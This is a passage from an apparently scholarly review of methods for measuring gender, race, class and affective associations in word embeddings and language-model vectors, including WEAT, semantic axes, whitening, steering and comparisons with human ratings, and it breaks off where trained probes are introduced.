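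The best evidence in the paper comes from comparing word vectors with labour and census statistics. Caliskan and colleagues scored 50 occupation words separately, dividing each word's s by the standard deviation of its cosines with all the attribute words. The scores had a correlation of 0.90 with the share of women in each occupation in American labour statistics for 2015. For 50 first names that both men and women use, the correlation with the share of each name's bearers who were women in the 1990 census was 0.84. These tests don't depend on a contrast between two hand-picked target lists, and they check each word against a known quantity. They also make the career and family result harder to interpret as prejudice, because the vectors evidently reflect who does which job.

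### What the effect size leaves out

If the four invented scores were a hundred times smaller, the effect size, d, would still be 1.92, because the standard deviation would shrink by the same factor. If each original score were instead 0.20 higher, all four occupations, including "nurse", would be closer to the male words than to the female ones, but d would again be 1.92. The effect size measures how cleanly two lists separate, so researchers need to look at the individual scores to see how strong an association is or whether the lists lean in opposite directions.

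In *Understanding Undesirable Word Embedding Associations*, Ethayarajh, Duvenaud and Hirst (2019) ran the association test with only one word in each target set, which makes the effect size always 2 or −2. "Door" came out as more male than "curtain" when the attributes were "masculine" and "feminine", but more female when they were "man" and "woman". With "manly" and "womanly", "dog" came out as more female than "cat" with the maximum effect size, even though the test statistic was only 0.001.

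Ethayarajh and colleagues describe such results as highly significant, with p-values of zero. But two target words can be divided in only two ways, and the p-value is zero only because the count leaves out the actual division. Including it gives a p-value of 0.5. The shortest target lists that Caliskan and colleagues used had six words each, which allow 924 divisions, so leaving one out can't account for their findings. The reversal of "door" and "curtain" is more worrying, because it shows that near-synonymous attribute words can produce opposite results.

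### Word frequency

Ethayarajh and colleagues also found that cosine similarity can make a neutral word appear gendered, a flaw that longer word lists don't fix. Under ideal training, a word w with no gender association has equal dot products with "he" and "she". Cosine similarity divides each dot product by the product of the two vectors' lengths, and frequent words tend to have longer vectors. If both dot products are 6, w has length 3, and the vectors for "she" and "he" have lengths 4 and 5, the cosines are 6/12 = 0.5 and 6/15 = 0.4, so w appears to lean female by 0.1. Comparing two target sets cancels this error only if it is equal in both.

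They proposed a measure that avoids dividing by the lengths of the separate attribute vectors, the relational inner product association (RIPA). For a single pair of attribute words x and y it is

β(w) = w·(x − y) / |x − y|

With ideal skip-gram vectors, this is proportional to log [ P(w | x) / P(w | y) ], so researchers can calculate the expected value from word counts and see what training has changed. Ethayarajh and colleagues did so for skip-gram vectors trained on Wikipedia. For 200 randomly chosen neutral words, the average strength of the gender association was 0.125 in the text and 0.119 in the vectors. For 68 stereotyped words, it rose from 0.253 in the text to 0.450 in the vectors. "Nurse" went from −0.190 to −1.047, where negative values indicate a female association. "Doctor" was also slightly female in the text, at −0.135, but was near zero in the vectors, at −0.059.

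So the vectors for "nurse" and "doctor" differed widely, but the two words hardly differed in their direct co-occurrence with words for men and women. Ethayarajh and colleagues attribute the amplification to shared contexts, which can give similar vectors to words that seldom occur together. Their co-occurrence figures depend on two estimated constants, but a wrong constant would have distorted the figures for neutral words as well. The finding also fits Caliskan and colleagues' remark that raw co-occurrence counts had given much weaker results in pilot work. *Detecting and Mitigating Indirect Stereotypes in Word Embeddings* (2023) notes that RIPA can't replace WEAT everywhere because it needs attribute words that come in pairs, such as "king" and "queen". "Pleasant" and "unpleasant" words have no natural partners.

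In *The Undesirable Dependence on Frequency of Gender Bias Metrics*, Valentini, Fernandez Slezak and colleagues (2023) examined how much word frequency matters in practice by scoring the whole vocabulary of English Wikipedia for gender. Common words tended to score as male in both skip-gram and GloVe vectors, and rare words tended to score as female in GloVe. To test whether this pattern came from Wikipedia's content, they shuffled all 1.7 billion words at random five times and retrained the vectors. Shuffling kept each word's frequency the same but removed its associations with other words. Common words still tended to score as male, with large effect sizes.

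Valentini and colleagues think the cause is that the male attribute words are more common than the female ones. "He" occurs 11.8 million times in their corpus and "she" 3.5 million times. A word's vector partly reflects its frequency, so frequent words end up closer to "he" for reasons unrelated to gender. They recommend instead a measure based on counts, the difference between a word's PMI with the female list and its PMI with the male list. In the shuffled text this measure showed no clear link with frequency, though it leaned slightly male throughout. But it is noisy for rare words and misses associations that arise through shared contexts, which is where Ethayarajh and colleagues found much of the stereotype in "nurse".

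The shuffling experiment shows that the gender scores of common words cannot validly be compared with those of rare ones. It weakens the occupation result less, because frequency could produce a correlation of 0.90 only if occupations with more women had steadily rarer names, and "nurse" and "teacher" are common words.

The results on race are more open to doubt. Van Loon, Giorgi and colleagues (2022), in *Negative Associations in Word Embeddings Predict anti-Black Bias Across Regions*, collected 1.12 billion tweets from 214 American metropolitan areas. They trained one word2vec model on a sample from all the areas, continued its training separately on 500,000 tweets from each, and ran the test with African American and European American names. At first the test seemed to work, because areas with higher anti-Black scores also had higher average scores on the racial IAT. The correlation was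 0.23, and controlling for poverty, education, population and region barely changed it.

Three of their five comparisons, however, went the wrong way. Where surveys found more racial resentment among white residents, for instance, the vectors showed less anti-Black bias. Van Loon and colleagues then added one more variable, the proportion of the names in each area's tweets that were distinctively Black. None of the five relationships remained significant:

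| Measure of racial attitudes or conditions | No controls | Standard controls | Control for name frequency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Implicit bias (IAT) | 0.23 | 0.22 | 0.06 |
| Stated preference for white people | 0.23 | 0.14 | 0.10 |
| Racial resentment | −0.19 | −0.10 | −0.05 |
| Opposition to affirmative action | −0.23 | −0.18 | −0.08 |
| Residential segregation | −0.19 | −0.12 | −0.12 |

Their explanation is that people use positive words more often than negative ones. Because vectors group words partly by frequency, rare names end up near the negative words. In areas where few Black Americans live, Black names are rare on Twitter, so the test score indicates prejudice regardless of what people there write about Black people.

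The case is strong for the IAT, where the coefficient falls to about a quarter of its original size. It is weaker for segregation, where adding name frequency shrinks the coefficient no more than the standard controls do. This control could also correct too much, because if prejudiced communities mention Black people less, name frequency is partly a result of the prejudice. Even so, a regional WEAT score for race means little unless the researcher has accounted for how common the names are. Van Loon and colleagues suggest controlling for name frequency directly or training vectors in a way that suppresses its influence. Caliskan and colleagues had dropped the African American names that were too rare in their corpus, along with an equal number of European American names chosen at random, but they didn't match the lists for frequency.

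### The choice of seed words

Every association test depends on its seed words, which researchers often take from earlier studies. In *Bad Seeds*, Antoniak and Mimno (2021) gathered 178 seed lists from 18 widely cited papers and found that seven of the papers had reused lists from earlier research on bias. Some lists contained the stereotypes they were supposed to measure. One for ugliness included "fat" and "wrinkled", and one for domestic work included "mom". The unpleasant words in the original WEAT include "jail", "poverty", "divorce" and "cancer". If a newspaper often reports on poverty among Black Americans, their names will lie closer to these words in embeddings trained on it, even if its reporting is sympathetic.

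Antoniak and Mimno tested how much the choice of word list matters by imagining a scholar who asks whether book reviewers portray women more negatively in one genre than in another. They trained vectors on 197,000 reviews of romances and 136,000 reviews of history and biography, resampling each collection 20 times, and measured how close six lists of female words from published studies were to unpleasantness. The lists roughly agreed in the romance reviews but varied widely in history and biography, so one list would show a clear difference between the genres and another would show none. Some lists differ in more than wording, since one consists of words like "sister" and "girl", while another contains "nanny", "librarians" and "socialite". Results also varied between lists in a large published set of vectors from Google News, so small collections were not the only cause.

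Lists can also fail to separate the groups they name. Antoniak and Mimno ranked the whole vocabulary along the line between two lists and measured how far apart the lists fell, on a scale from 0 to 1. Career and family words scored 0.93, but Black and white surnames derived from American population data scored 0.05, partly because "Harris" and "Robinson" appear in both lists. Any test with those surnames would compare two nearly identical groups of words.

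A permutation test does not guard against this problem, since it only rearranges the words already on the lists. Antoniak and Mimno recommend running every test with several alternative lists and publishing all of them. This matters most for the specialised collections that social scientists favour. Matsui and Ferrara observe that social scientists often want vectors that closely fit one body of text, which engineers would normally avoid as overfitting. *What are the biases in my word embedding?* (2018) instead uses a program to find the tests. The program takes a set of vectors and a list of target words, such as names, and returns the associations that remain significant after correcting for the number of comparisons. This keeps researchers from picking attribute words that give the expected answer, but someone must still supply the target words and decide which results are stereotypes.

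### Vectors from language models

With contextual models, researchers must first decide which vectors to test, and the choice matters. Some place each word in a sentence with little other content, while others average its vectors over many real sentences. *FairLangProc* (2025), a software package for measuring bias in language models, includes WEAT but requires users to specify how to extract the vectors.

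A second difficulty is that in many language models all the vectors point in roughly the same direction, a condition called anisotropy. Ono, Ross and Saiki (2026), in *Calibrating WEAT Against Anisotropy*, took 2,000 random vectors from each of seven models and found an average cosine of 0.06 in word2vec, 0.82 in BERT and 0.997 in GPT-2. When any two words have a cosine of nearly 1, a few dominant directions can obscure the differences the test relies on.

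Their remedy is whitening, which subtracts the average vector and then stretches or shrinks each direction until the vectors vary equally in all of them. They ran the ten original tests on all seven models before and after whitening, averaging each word's contextual vectors over up to 20 Wikipedia sentences. Of the 70 results, 12 lost significance after whitening and 10 gained it. In GPT-2, weapons had seemed more closely associated with pleasant words than musical instruments were (d = −0.87), and whitening reversed this to the usual human association (d = 1.05).

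The whitened result is probably the right one for GPT-2, because whitening also raised the correlation between the model's cosines and people's judgements of word similarity from 0.26 to 0.62. For word2vec, whitening barely changed the agreement with human judgements, so there is no similar reason to prefer the whitened result. Yet three of word2vec's ten results lost significance after whitening, including both tests that link men with mathematics or science and women with the arts. At least one of word2vec's two sets of results, original or whitened, must be misleading, but we can't tell which from these data.

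The race results were again the least stable. Eight of the 12 results that lost significance concerned names and pleasantness, and in GloVe the effect for the longest list of names fell from 0.95 to 0.24. Ono and colleagues don't settle on a cause. Name frequency is a plausible one, since earlier work found that the dominant directions in word vectors partly encode frequency, and whitening shrinks those directions. But it can't be the only cause, because the race results all remained significant in RoBERTa and grew slightly in a related model.

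The newest of these seven models dates from 2021, but *Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) applied WEAT to two recent embedding models, from the Gemma and Qwen3 families, which turn whole texts as well as words into vectors. It compared 20 job postings in "agentic" language, which stresses qualities such as ambition, with 20 in "communal" language, which stresses qualities such as care for others. The agentic postings were relatively closer to male words than the communal ones were, with effect sizes from 1.01 to 1.45 across job titles and full descriptions. So the pattern that Caliskan and colleagues found in 2017 persists in much newer vectors. The paper also infers from the effect size that communal postings are closer to female words than to male ones. This doesn't follow, because both groups could lean male, as with the occupations whose scores all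 rose by 0.20. The scores of individual postings, which the paper also plots, are the right evidence for that claim.

*Understanding the Self-Reflection Mechanisms of LLMs through Biased Attitude Associations* (2026) describes a line of research that offers an alternative to cosine-based tests for such models. These methods first isolate the part of the space that carries a particular attitude, such as pleasantness, and then measure words only within that part.

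### From vectors to behaviour

Vector tests and prompt-based tests measure different things. In a prompt-based test, a researcher gives a language model some text, such as two applications that differ only in the name, and records what it writes or chooses. *Linguistic Triggers* uses both kinds of test, but on different models. It tested the behaviour of chat models and the vectors of separate embedding models. It rightly treats the vector results as indirect support, not as an explanation of the chat models' behaviour.

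Evidence is mixed on whether association tests predict how a system behaves in practical tasks. Van Loon and colleagues cite a 2020 study by Seraphina Goldfarb-Tarrant and others in which bias in word vectors did not meaningfully correlate with bias in applications built on them. Ono and colleagues cite more recent research on models that combine images and text, where association scores did correlate with performance on practical tasks. For language models, the survey *Implicit Bias in LLMs* (2025) concludes that prompting predicts behaviour on specific tasks better than tests of embeddings do. This is to be expected, since a prompt-based test measures the model's output directly, after any processing that could have amplified or suppressed an association in its vectors.

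Caliskan and colleagues gave an example of biased behaviour in Google Translate. Turkish uses the same pronoun for men and women, but at the time the system translated a pair of Turkish sentences as "He is a doctor. She is a nurse." The translations match the stereotype in the GloVe vectors, but they did not examine how the translation system worked internally. The system and the vectors could have learned the pattern separately from similar text.

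## Directions in the space compared with human ratings

An association test gives one number for a contrast between lists. A researcher who wants to know whether vectors reflect what people think of a single thing, such as how upper-class they consider opera, needs a scale on which to place the word and human judgements to compare with the result. Psychologists have collected such judgements since the 1950s. In Charles Osgood's technique, the semantic differential, people place a word between two opposites, for example by judging whether "dictator" is closer to "smooth" or to "rough". Subtracting the vector for "poor" from the vector for "rich" gives a similar scale, a direction called a semantic axis, along which every word in the vocabulary has a position.

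### Building an axis

A single pair of opposites makes an unreliable axis, partly because "rich" also describes soil and sauces. Kozlowski, Taddy and Evans (2018), in *The Geometry of Culture*, therefore averaged the differences between several pairs:

d = (1/N) Σ (pⱼ − nⱼ)

Here pⱼ and nⱼ are the vectors, each scaled to length 1, for the two seed words in pair j, such as "richest" and "poorest" or "affluence" and "poverty", and N is the number of pairs. A word's position, or projection, is its cosine with d.

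In an invented two-dimensional space, "rich" is (1, 0), "poor" is (0.6, 0.8), "affluent" is (0.8, 0.6) and "impoverished" is (0, 1). Subtracting "poor" from "rich" gives (0.4, −0.8), and subtracting "impoverished" from "affluent" gives (0.8, −0.4). The average of these differences, (0.6, −0.6), is the class axis. If "opera" is (3, 2) and "rap" is (2, 3), their cosine with each other is 0.92, because both are kinds of music. Their cosines with the axis are 0.20 and −0.20, which puts "opera" on the rich side and "rap" on the poor side. Projection can therefore reveal a social difference between words that are similar overall.

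Taking a word's cosine with d is almost the same calculation as in the Word Embedding Association Test (WEAT). If the seed vectors all have length 1, the cosine is the word's WEAT score s divided by the length of d, which is the same for every word, so the two methods rank words identically when they use the same seed words. The studies of axes add a check of each word against people's ratings, on many more scales.

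Grand, Blank and colleagues (2018), in *Semantic projection*, measured how closely the direction from a single word pair matches the direction from other pairs for the same property. They built each axis from three words at either end, such as "large", "big" and "huge" against "small", "little" and "tiny", which gives nine pairwise differences. On average, each difference was about 57 degrees from the average of the other eight, and about 85 degrees from the axis for an unrelated property. A single pair therefore gives only a rough estimate of a property's direction.

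They also found that an axis matches human ratings better when it is defined by words at both ends. Across their experiments, the median correlation with human ratings was 0.47 for the full axis, 0.18 for the words at the "more" end alone and zero for those at the "less" end alone. A plausible reason is that the closeness of an animal's name to "big" depends on everything the two words have in common. The name shares much of the same with "small", so subtracting "small" leaves mainly size.

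### Class, gender and race

Kozlowski, Taddy and Evans surveyed 398 Americans on Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. Respondents rated 59 items from 0 to 100 on three scales: feminine to masculine, white to African American, and working class to upper class. The items were occupations, foods, clothes, vehicles, kinds of music, sports and first names. The researchers correlated the average ratings with the words' projections in four sets of vectors.

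| Text and method | Gender | Race |
|---|---|---|
| Google News, word2vec | 0.88 | 0.70 |
| Web pages, GloVe | 0.90 | 0.42 |
| Wikipedia, fastText | 0.87 | 0.49 |
| Google Books, word2vec | 0.78 | 0.17 |

For class, the correlations ranged from 0.40 to 0.60.

First names slightly inflate the gender result, because a name's gender is nearly part of its meaning. But the result doesn't depend on names alone. Within each category, the researchers also took every pair of items with clearly different average ratings, such as steak and salad, and checked whether the Google News vectors put them in the same order as the ratings did. In most categories, the orders matched more than 80 per cent of the time.

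The weak result for race in Google Books may be due to the many technical and scientific works in the corpus. The researchers also converted the books to lower case, which left four pairs of seed words for race instead of six. The class axis may be too narrow. Kozlowski, Taddy and Evans (2019) noted in the published version of their article that sociologists usually treat class as a composite of affluence, education, occupation, status and taste, but an axis built from "rich" and "poor" captures mainly affluence.

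In one of their examples, survey respondents rated techno as fairly white, and the vectors gave a similar result, although Black musicians in Detroit were among the genre's originators in the 1980s. Both reflected a current association rather than the genre's history. A high correlation with ratings is evidence that vectors reflect what people believe, whether or not it is true.

These social directions account for little of the variation among all the Google News vectors: 0.57 per cent for gender, 0.48 per cent for race and 0.47 per cent for class. Even the direction that accounts for the most variation covers only 3.65 per cent. A researcher could therefore miss a direction that closely matches human judgement unless they looked for it.

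### Why some scales work better than others

Grand and colleagues tested 52 combinations of a category and a property, such as animals by size or sports by danger. About 25 people rated the items in each combination. The correlations between these ratings and the items' positions along the corresponding direction in the space ranged from −0.15 for cities by cost to 0.94 for first names by gender. The correlation for professions by whether people do them indoors or outdoors was also negative, at −0.12. The match was statistically significant on both of their measures in 31 of the 52 combinations.

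Human ratings are noisy, and no method can match them better than people match each other. Adjusting for this raised the median correlation that Grand and colleagues found from 0.47 to 0.61. They also report that the vectors order pairs of items 90 per cent as consistently as people do. The vectors agreed with the average rating on 65 per cent of pairs, and individual people agreed with it on 73 per cent. The 90 per cent figure overstates the vectors' performance because guessing would give 50 per cent agreement. Above that baseline, the vectors achieved about two-thirds of the human level of agreement.

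Beliefs about kinds of people are harder to recover from word embeddings. In *When do Word Embeddings Accurately Reflect Surveys on our Beliefs About People?*, Joseph and Morgan (2020) asked 247 Americans about 57 identities, including "nurse", "thug", "senator" and "toddler". The questions covered 17 dimensions, such as age, gender, race, goodness, strength and how strongly the identity made respondents think of institutions like the family or medicine. They tried twelve published sets of vectors, several lists of seed words and five ways of calculating a word's position. The correlation between the words' positions and the human ratings averaged 0.32 over all the combinations and three older sets of ratings.

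The main finding was that accuracy depended more on the choice of dimension than on the choice of method. Accuracy was highest for associations with institutions, high for gender and low for race. The best predictor of accuracy was how much a dimension's average ratings varied between identities (a correlation of 0.91).

Differences in how widely words' true positions vary can produce much of this pattern. Suppose that an axis measures each word's true position with a random error whose standard deviation is 1. If the true positions have a standard deviation of 2, the correlation between measured and true positions is 2/√(2² + 1²), or 0.89. If they have a standard deviation of 0.5, the correlation is 0.5/√(0.5² + 1²), or 0.45, although the axis is just as precise. Most of the identities in Joseph and Morgan's study differ little in how Black or white people think they are. Joseph and Morgan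 point out that a list of strongly racialised identities without strong gender associations might have reversed the results for race and gender. The earlier survey had the same problem with clothing, for which race ratings hardly varied. The Google News vectors put only 52 per cent of the clothing pairs in the right order, compared with 100 per cent for first names.

A low correlation for race is therefore weak evidence that vectors lack information about race. For the same reason, the correlations of about 0.9 for gender don't extend to subjects on which people's associations are mild. Joseph and Morgan also examined single beliefs, using the best method for each dimension. The vectors placed an identity on the correct side of the others 75 per cent of the time on average, and nearly 100 per cent of the time for the most extreme beliefs. They placed "thug" and "criminal", the identities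 that respondents thought most likely to be Black, correctly every time on that dimension, but not "liberal". Nobody has explained why the vectors reflect some moderate beliefs and not others.

### Three dimensions in people and in language models

The scales people use to rate words overlap. People tend to rate the same words as both soft and kind, or as both strong and big. Three dimensions account for most of the differences among ratings. Osgood called them evaluation (good or bad), potency (strong or weak) and activity (active or passive), and later researchers often call similar dimensions valence, dominance and arousal. Researchers found the same three in many countries, which led some psychologists to think they were universal.

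Kozlowski, Dai and Boutyline (2025), in *Semantic Structure in Large Language Model Embeddings*, looked for this structure in the input tables of language models, which hold one static vector per entry. They used a recent survey in which 1,750 Americans rated 360 words, and about 24 people rated each word on each scale. They mainly tested three sizes of Gemma 3, a family of open models from Google. They kept 28 scales, such as kind–cruel and foolish–wise, and the 301 words that have their own entry in the table, and built each axis from ten pairs of opposites. Across the scales, the correlation between projections and average ratings ranged from 0.3 to 0.7. Models from the Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 families gave similar but somewhat weaker results.

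To look for underlying dimensions, the researchers used principal components analysis, which finds the combinations of scales that account for as much of the variation as possible. Three components accounted for between 40 and 55 per cent of the variation in the projections, compared with about 11 per cent if the 28 scales had been independent. The first component was clearly evaluation, and the third was roughly activity. The second was a poor match for potency. Its strongest scales were blank–colourful and bland–savoury, with "plain" at one end and "spicy" at the other, and the researchers call it "vibrancy". The models therefore resemble human ratings in having a few broad dimensions, but those dimensions only partly match the human ones.

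The 40 to 55 per cent is a share of the variation in words' positions on 28 scales that psychologists and sociologists chose. The Google News figure, under 4 per cent for the largest component, is a share of all the variation between words, including topic and grammar, so the two results are compatible. Three dimensions summarise how people rate words fairly well but leave out most of what word vectors contain.

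Whitening, the correction that Ono and colleagues applied to association tests, reduced the average correlation with human ratings by about 20 per cent, although it had improved GPT-2's agreement with human judgements. Whitening shrinks the dominant directions in the space, so its effect depends on what those directions contain. In GPT-2 they evidently obscured meaning, whereas in Gemma they seem to include some of the overlap between good, kind and beautiful that also appears in people's ratings. Researchers therefore can't assume that whitening helps a given model without testing it against human data.

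In *Semantic Structure of Feature Space in Large Language Models*, Kozlowski and Boutyline (2026) repeated the analysis on hidden states, the vectors a model computes in its middle layers. They gave each word to the model in four short prompts, such as a request to define it, and averaged the vectors. This let them use all 360 words, along with 32 scales. In two Llama models, the correlations with human ratings ranged from just over 0.3 to above 0.8. They were slightly higher in the model with 3 billion parameters than in the one with 70 billion.

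The words' positions showed the low-dimensional pattern too, with the first three components accounting for more than 70 per cent of the variation. The researchers also analysed the 32 axes without reference to particular words. Three components accounted for over 45 per cent of the variation in the small model and over 33 per cent in the large one, compared with about 9 per cent for unrelated axes. Only the first component, evaluation, matched its human counterpart well. The second and third matched only after the researchers allowed all three to rotate together. The evidence is therefore strong for evaluation as a shared dimension, but weaker for potency and activity.

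### Moving a word along an axis

A correlation with human ratings does not show that the model uses the information. Both studies of language models tested whether it does by steering, which means changing a vector along an axis and observing how the model behaves.

Kozlowski, Dai and Boutyline asked each model which of two opposites it associated more with a word, such as "kind" or "cruel" for "winter", and recorded the probability of each answer. They then shifted the word's input embedding along a different axis, such as beautiful–ugly, by 35 per cent of its length and repeated the question. Moving "winter" towards "beautiful" also raised the probability that the model would answer "kind". These side effects were larger when the cosine between the two axes was higher. In the smallest model, shifts along the most closely aligned axes changed the answer probabilities by about 10 percentage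 points on average. The effects were weaker but still clear in the larger models.

Kozlowski and Boutyline steered the hidden states instead, changing them only where the rated word appeared in the prompt, so the model's answer could change only through its representation of that word. Again, the side effects grew with the cosine between the axes. They were much weaker in the 70-billion-parameter model, but the effect on the steered axis was also weaker, by roughly a factor of ten. Steering seems to have less effect on the larger model in general, so its smaller side effects don't mean that its representations of the scales are more distinct.

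These tests are good evidence that the models use a word's position on such axes, at least when asked directly for an association. The explanation for the side effects is less certain. Both papers attribute them to geometry, since moving a vector along one axis also moves it along any axis that overlaps with it. But the side effects might also come from an inference in a later layer that beautiful things tend to be kind. The two explanations make nearly the same predictions, because the scales that overlap in the vectors are mostly those that people link. In Gemma, the cosines between axes correlated at 0.76 with the links in the survey. Distinguishing the explanations would require testing pairs of axes that overlap in the vectors but not in people's judgements, or the reverse.

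### Why BERT seemed to lack emotional meaning

Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2022) had earlier reached a more negative conclusion in *Representing affect information in word embeddings*, reporting that plain BERT did not "saliently encode" how pleasant, arousing or dominant words are. They used human ratings of these qualities to compare four sets of vectors: GloVe, BERT given each word on its own, a version of BERT with extra training on emotional Reddit comments, and BERT vectors gathered from film reviews.

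| Measure | GloVe | BERT, word alone | BERT, emotion training | BERT, film reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dominance: correlation with the better of the top two components | 0.32 | 0.11 | 0.28 | 0.38 |
| Similarity of 80 emotion words: correlation with human ratings | 0.27 | 0.12 | 0.25 | 0.31 |
| Dominance: accuracy of a linear classifier | 0.73 | 0.74 | 0.70 | 0.85 |
| Valence: accuracy of a linear classifier | 0.75 | 0.76 | 0.68 | 0.85 |

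Only the first two measures support the negative conclusion. On the others, which come from a simple classifier trained to sort words into high and low, plain BERT did as well as GloVe. On a separate sample of 130 emotion words, the classifier sorted 93 per cent correctly by pleasantness with BERT embeddings, against 84 per cent with GloVe.

The results differ because the methods measure different things. The first tests whether an emotional quality is one of the two most prominent directions in the space. Gender in the Google News vectors would also fail that test, since its axis covers about half a per cent of their variation, yet the axis has a correlation of 0.88 with people's ratings. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the top two components may be too few to judge by. Their results are better read as showing that emotional meaning is present in plain BERT but far from dominant.

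The results also depend on how researchers extract the vectors. A model like BERT learned from whole passages, so a word on its own is an unusual input. With film reviews as context, the same model's score on valence rose from 0.76 to 0.85, though some of that gain may come from the mood of the reviews rather than the words themselves. Averaging over more neutral text avoids most of this problem. Chersoni, Santus and colleagues (2021) found in *Decoding Word Embeddings with Brain-Based Semantic Features* that BERT vectors averaged over 1,000 Wikipedia sentences matched human ratings as well as the best static vectors.

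Model size explains little of the difference between the 2022 result and the later ones. The smaller Llama model did slightly better than one more than twenty times as large, and BERT did well when researchers used suitable context and a suitable measure. The choice of model matters somewhat, since Gemma's input table gave higher correlations than those of Llama and Qwen. No study has varied model, extraction and measure together on the same words and ratings, so we can't say exactly how much each contributes. But the results in Zhang and colleagues' table differ even though the model and ratings stay the same, which suggests that the difference comes mainly from extraction and measurement.

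### Social and sensory features

One might expect text to convey the sensory qualities of words less well than their social ones. Chersoni and colleagues compared the two using ratings that the neuroscientist Jeffrey Binder and colleagues had collected for 535 words. The 65 rated features, chosen to match known systems in the brain, range from colour, taste and pain to communication, harm and sadness. Chersoni and colleagues trained a regression to predict the ratings from the vectors, rather than building axes from opposites, and tested it on each word in turn after training on the others.

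Across ten kinds of vector, the average correlation for a feature ranged from 0.69 to 0.77, while random vectors gave about zero. Correlations were highest for features related to thinking, causes and social life, and were also high for emotions. They were lower for most bodily senses and especially low for space and time. This fits the idea that people learn about abstract and social matters largely through language but learn about physical sensations, such as the feel of sandpaper, through direct experience.

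The division isn't clean. Colour, shape, movement, loudness, music and taste were among the well-predicted features, but the vectors predicted "fast" much better than "slow" and did not seem to distinguish brightness from darkness. They also predicted negative emotions better than positive ones. People find some sensory facts worth writing down often enough for a program to learn them from text, but not others. Grand and colleagues had found the same unevenness within a single property, intelligence, which their vectors recovered for some categories but not for others.

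Contextual and static vectors had much the same strengths and weaknesses, so BERT's training didn't give it access to a different kind of knowledge about words. Later work on large language models found a similar divide. *Does Conceptual Representation Require Embodiment?* (2023) compared models' knowledge of concepts with people's and found that text alone was enough for emotion but gave a poor picture of sensory and motor qualities. *The Grounding Gap* (2026) complicates this for abstract concepts. When 21 recent models were asked for the properties of concepts in two experiments, they differed consistently from people in how much they tied abstract concepts to experience. But the study also found internal features in Gemma models related to the senses, inner states and social life, so what a model represents can evidently differ from what it writes when asked.

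### Repairing an axis with human ratings

Any measure built on opposites depends on the seed words, which had already proved a weakness of association tests. Joseph and Morgan found that, for most dimensions, it made little difference whether they took the seed words from earlier studies or from the labels on their own survey scale. For gender, however, using the survey's labels instead of "he" and "she" lowered the correlation with human ratings by about 0.5.

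Erk and Apidianaki (2024), in *Adjusting Interpretable Dimensions in Embedding Space with Human Judgments*, tried to correct bad axes by adding human ratings for some of the words. Ratings alone don't work, because the GloVe vectors have 300 numbers each and a typical category has only about 50 rated words. With so many more numbers than words, some direction nearly always reproduces the ratings exactly, whatever they are. Erk and Apidianaki confirmed this by shuffling the ratings among the words, and they still got a perfect fit every time. A direction fitted to ratings alone predicts almost nothing about new words, and it put only 54 per cent of pairs in the right order when tested on words left out of the fitting.

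Seed words narrow the choice. Erk and Apidianaki looked for the direction f that minimises

α · Σ (w·f − c·y − b)² + (1 − α) · (1 − cos(d, f))

The first part penalises a poor fit between f and the ratings, where y is the average rating of a word w, and c and b convert ratings to the scale of the vectors. The second part penalises distance between f and d, the ordinary axis built from seed words. α sets the balance between the two parts, and low values worked well. The best version also added the seed words to the data as if people had given them extreme ratings.

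The table gives the percentage of pairs in the right order with seed words alone and then with this best version. The last column gives the percentage from ranking words by how common they are.

| Ratings to predict | GloVe | BERT | RoBERTa | Word frequency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Properties of objects | 64 → 80 | 64 → 71 | 57 → 69 | 58 |
| Complexity | 74 → 72 | 69 → 72 | 74 → 73 | 65 |
| Formality | 73 → 69 | 64 → 69 | 67 → 71 | 63 |

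For properties of objects, the ratings helped most where the original axis was worst. The gain averaged 27 percentage points in the fifth of cases with the weakest axes and under 2 in the fifth with the strongest. For example, the seed words for the wealth axis had placed tights and stockings too far toward the expensive end, and the ratings corrected this.

Formality is the only clearly pragmatic quality in these studies. A GloVe axis built from five pairs of seed words, including "test" and "verify", ordered 73 per cent of word pairs as people did. Rare words tend to be more formal, but frequency alone reached only 63 per cent, so the axis captured more than rarity. Adding human ratings made the results worse for GloVe and somewhat better for the other two models. Erk and Apidianaki had kept only words on which raters largely agreed, so results for the whole vocabulary would probably be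 lower. The words also differ in what they refer to, so it is unclear how much of the axis reflects subject matter, such as law or administration, rather than formality itself.

Correcting the axis with human ratings suits psychologists, who want it to agree with people. Erk and Apidianaki recognise that this is less useful for measuring prejudice, because the raters may be prejudiced and the corrected axis would reflect their views. The method also needs ratings from the population being studied. Kozlowski, Taddy and Evans considered weighting their seed pairs to fit the survey, but decided against it because readers from 1900 can no longer be surveyed.

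### What an average rating hides

All these studies compare vectors with average human ratings. If half the respondents put feminists at 10 on a scale from bad to good and half put them at 90, the average is 50, the same as for a word that everyone finds neutral. An axis that places "feminist" in the middle would be scored as correct even though it matches no respondent's opinion.

Average ratings also mostly reflect the majority's views. Suppose that 80 per cent of respondents belong to one group and 20 per cent to another, and that the two groups' ratings are equally spread out but uncorrelated. The overall average then correlates at 0.97 with the majority's ratings and at 0.24 with the minority's. Vectors that reproduced the average perfectly would therefore predict the minority's ratings poorly.

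Leaving out material on which raters disagree tends to hide such divisions further. Grand and colleagues dropped four combinations on which raters hardly agreed, and Kozlowski, Dai and Boutyline left out the liberal–conservative scale because its ratings varied too much. Both teams had sound statistical reasons, but sociologists often want to study disputed associations. Joseph and Morgan assume that their respondents can represent American culture as a whole, though they note that researchers know of many exceptions.

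Like average survey ratings, word vectors combine the associations of many people, but they are weighted by who writes and how much. Google News stories and Mechanical Turk ratings come from different people, so a mismatch may mean that the vectors are inaccurate or only that they reflect a different group. A match is also ambiguous, because an average rating can hide the views of a minority. Kozlowski, Taddy and Evans weighted their respondents to resemble the American population by race, sex and education, which made the ratings more representative but left Black respondents a minority in the average. Even if many of them rated techno as Black because they associated it with Detroit, the average rating could still have been white.

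## Trained probes and the identity of the speaker

When people rate how upper-class opera is, they are judging the music, not the person who mentions it. To look for information about speakers, researchers usually take texts by people whose age, gender or education they know and train a probe to predict these traits from the texts' vectors.

### How researchers build a probe

Suppose a researcher has 10,000 product reviews and knows whether each author is under 35 or over 45. She runs the reviews through a language model and averages the word vectors in each review to get one vector per review. She then keeps the language model frozen, or unchanged, and trains a small classifier, called a probe, to predict the age group from 8,000 of the vectors. She tests the probe on the other 2,000 because a flexible classifier can simply memorise the reviews it learns from. She could use the same method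 with labels such as "polite" or "formal".

The simplest probe is linear:

p = σ(w·x + b)

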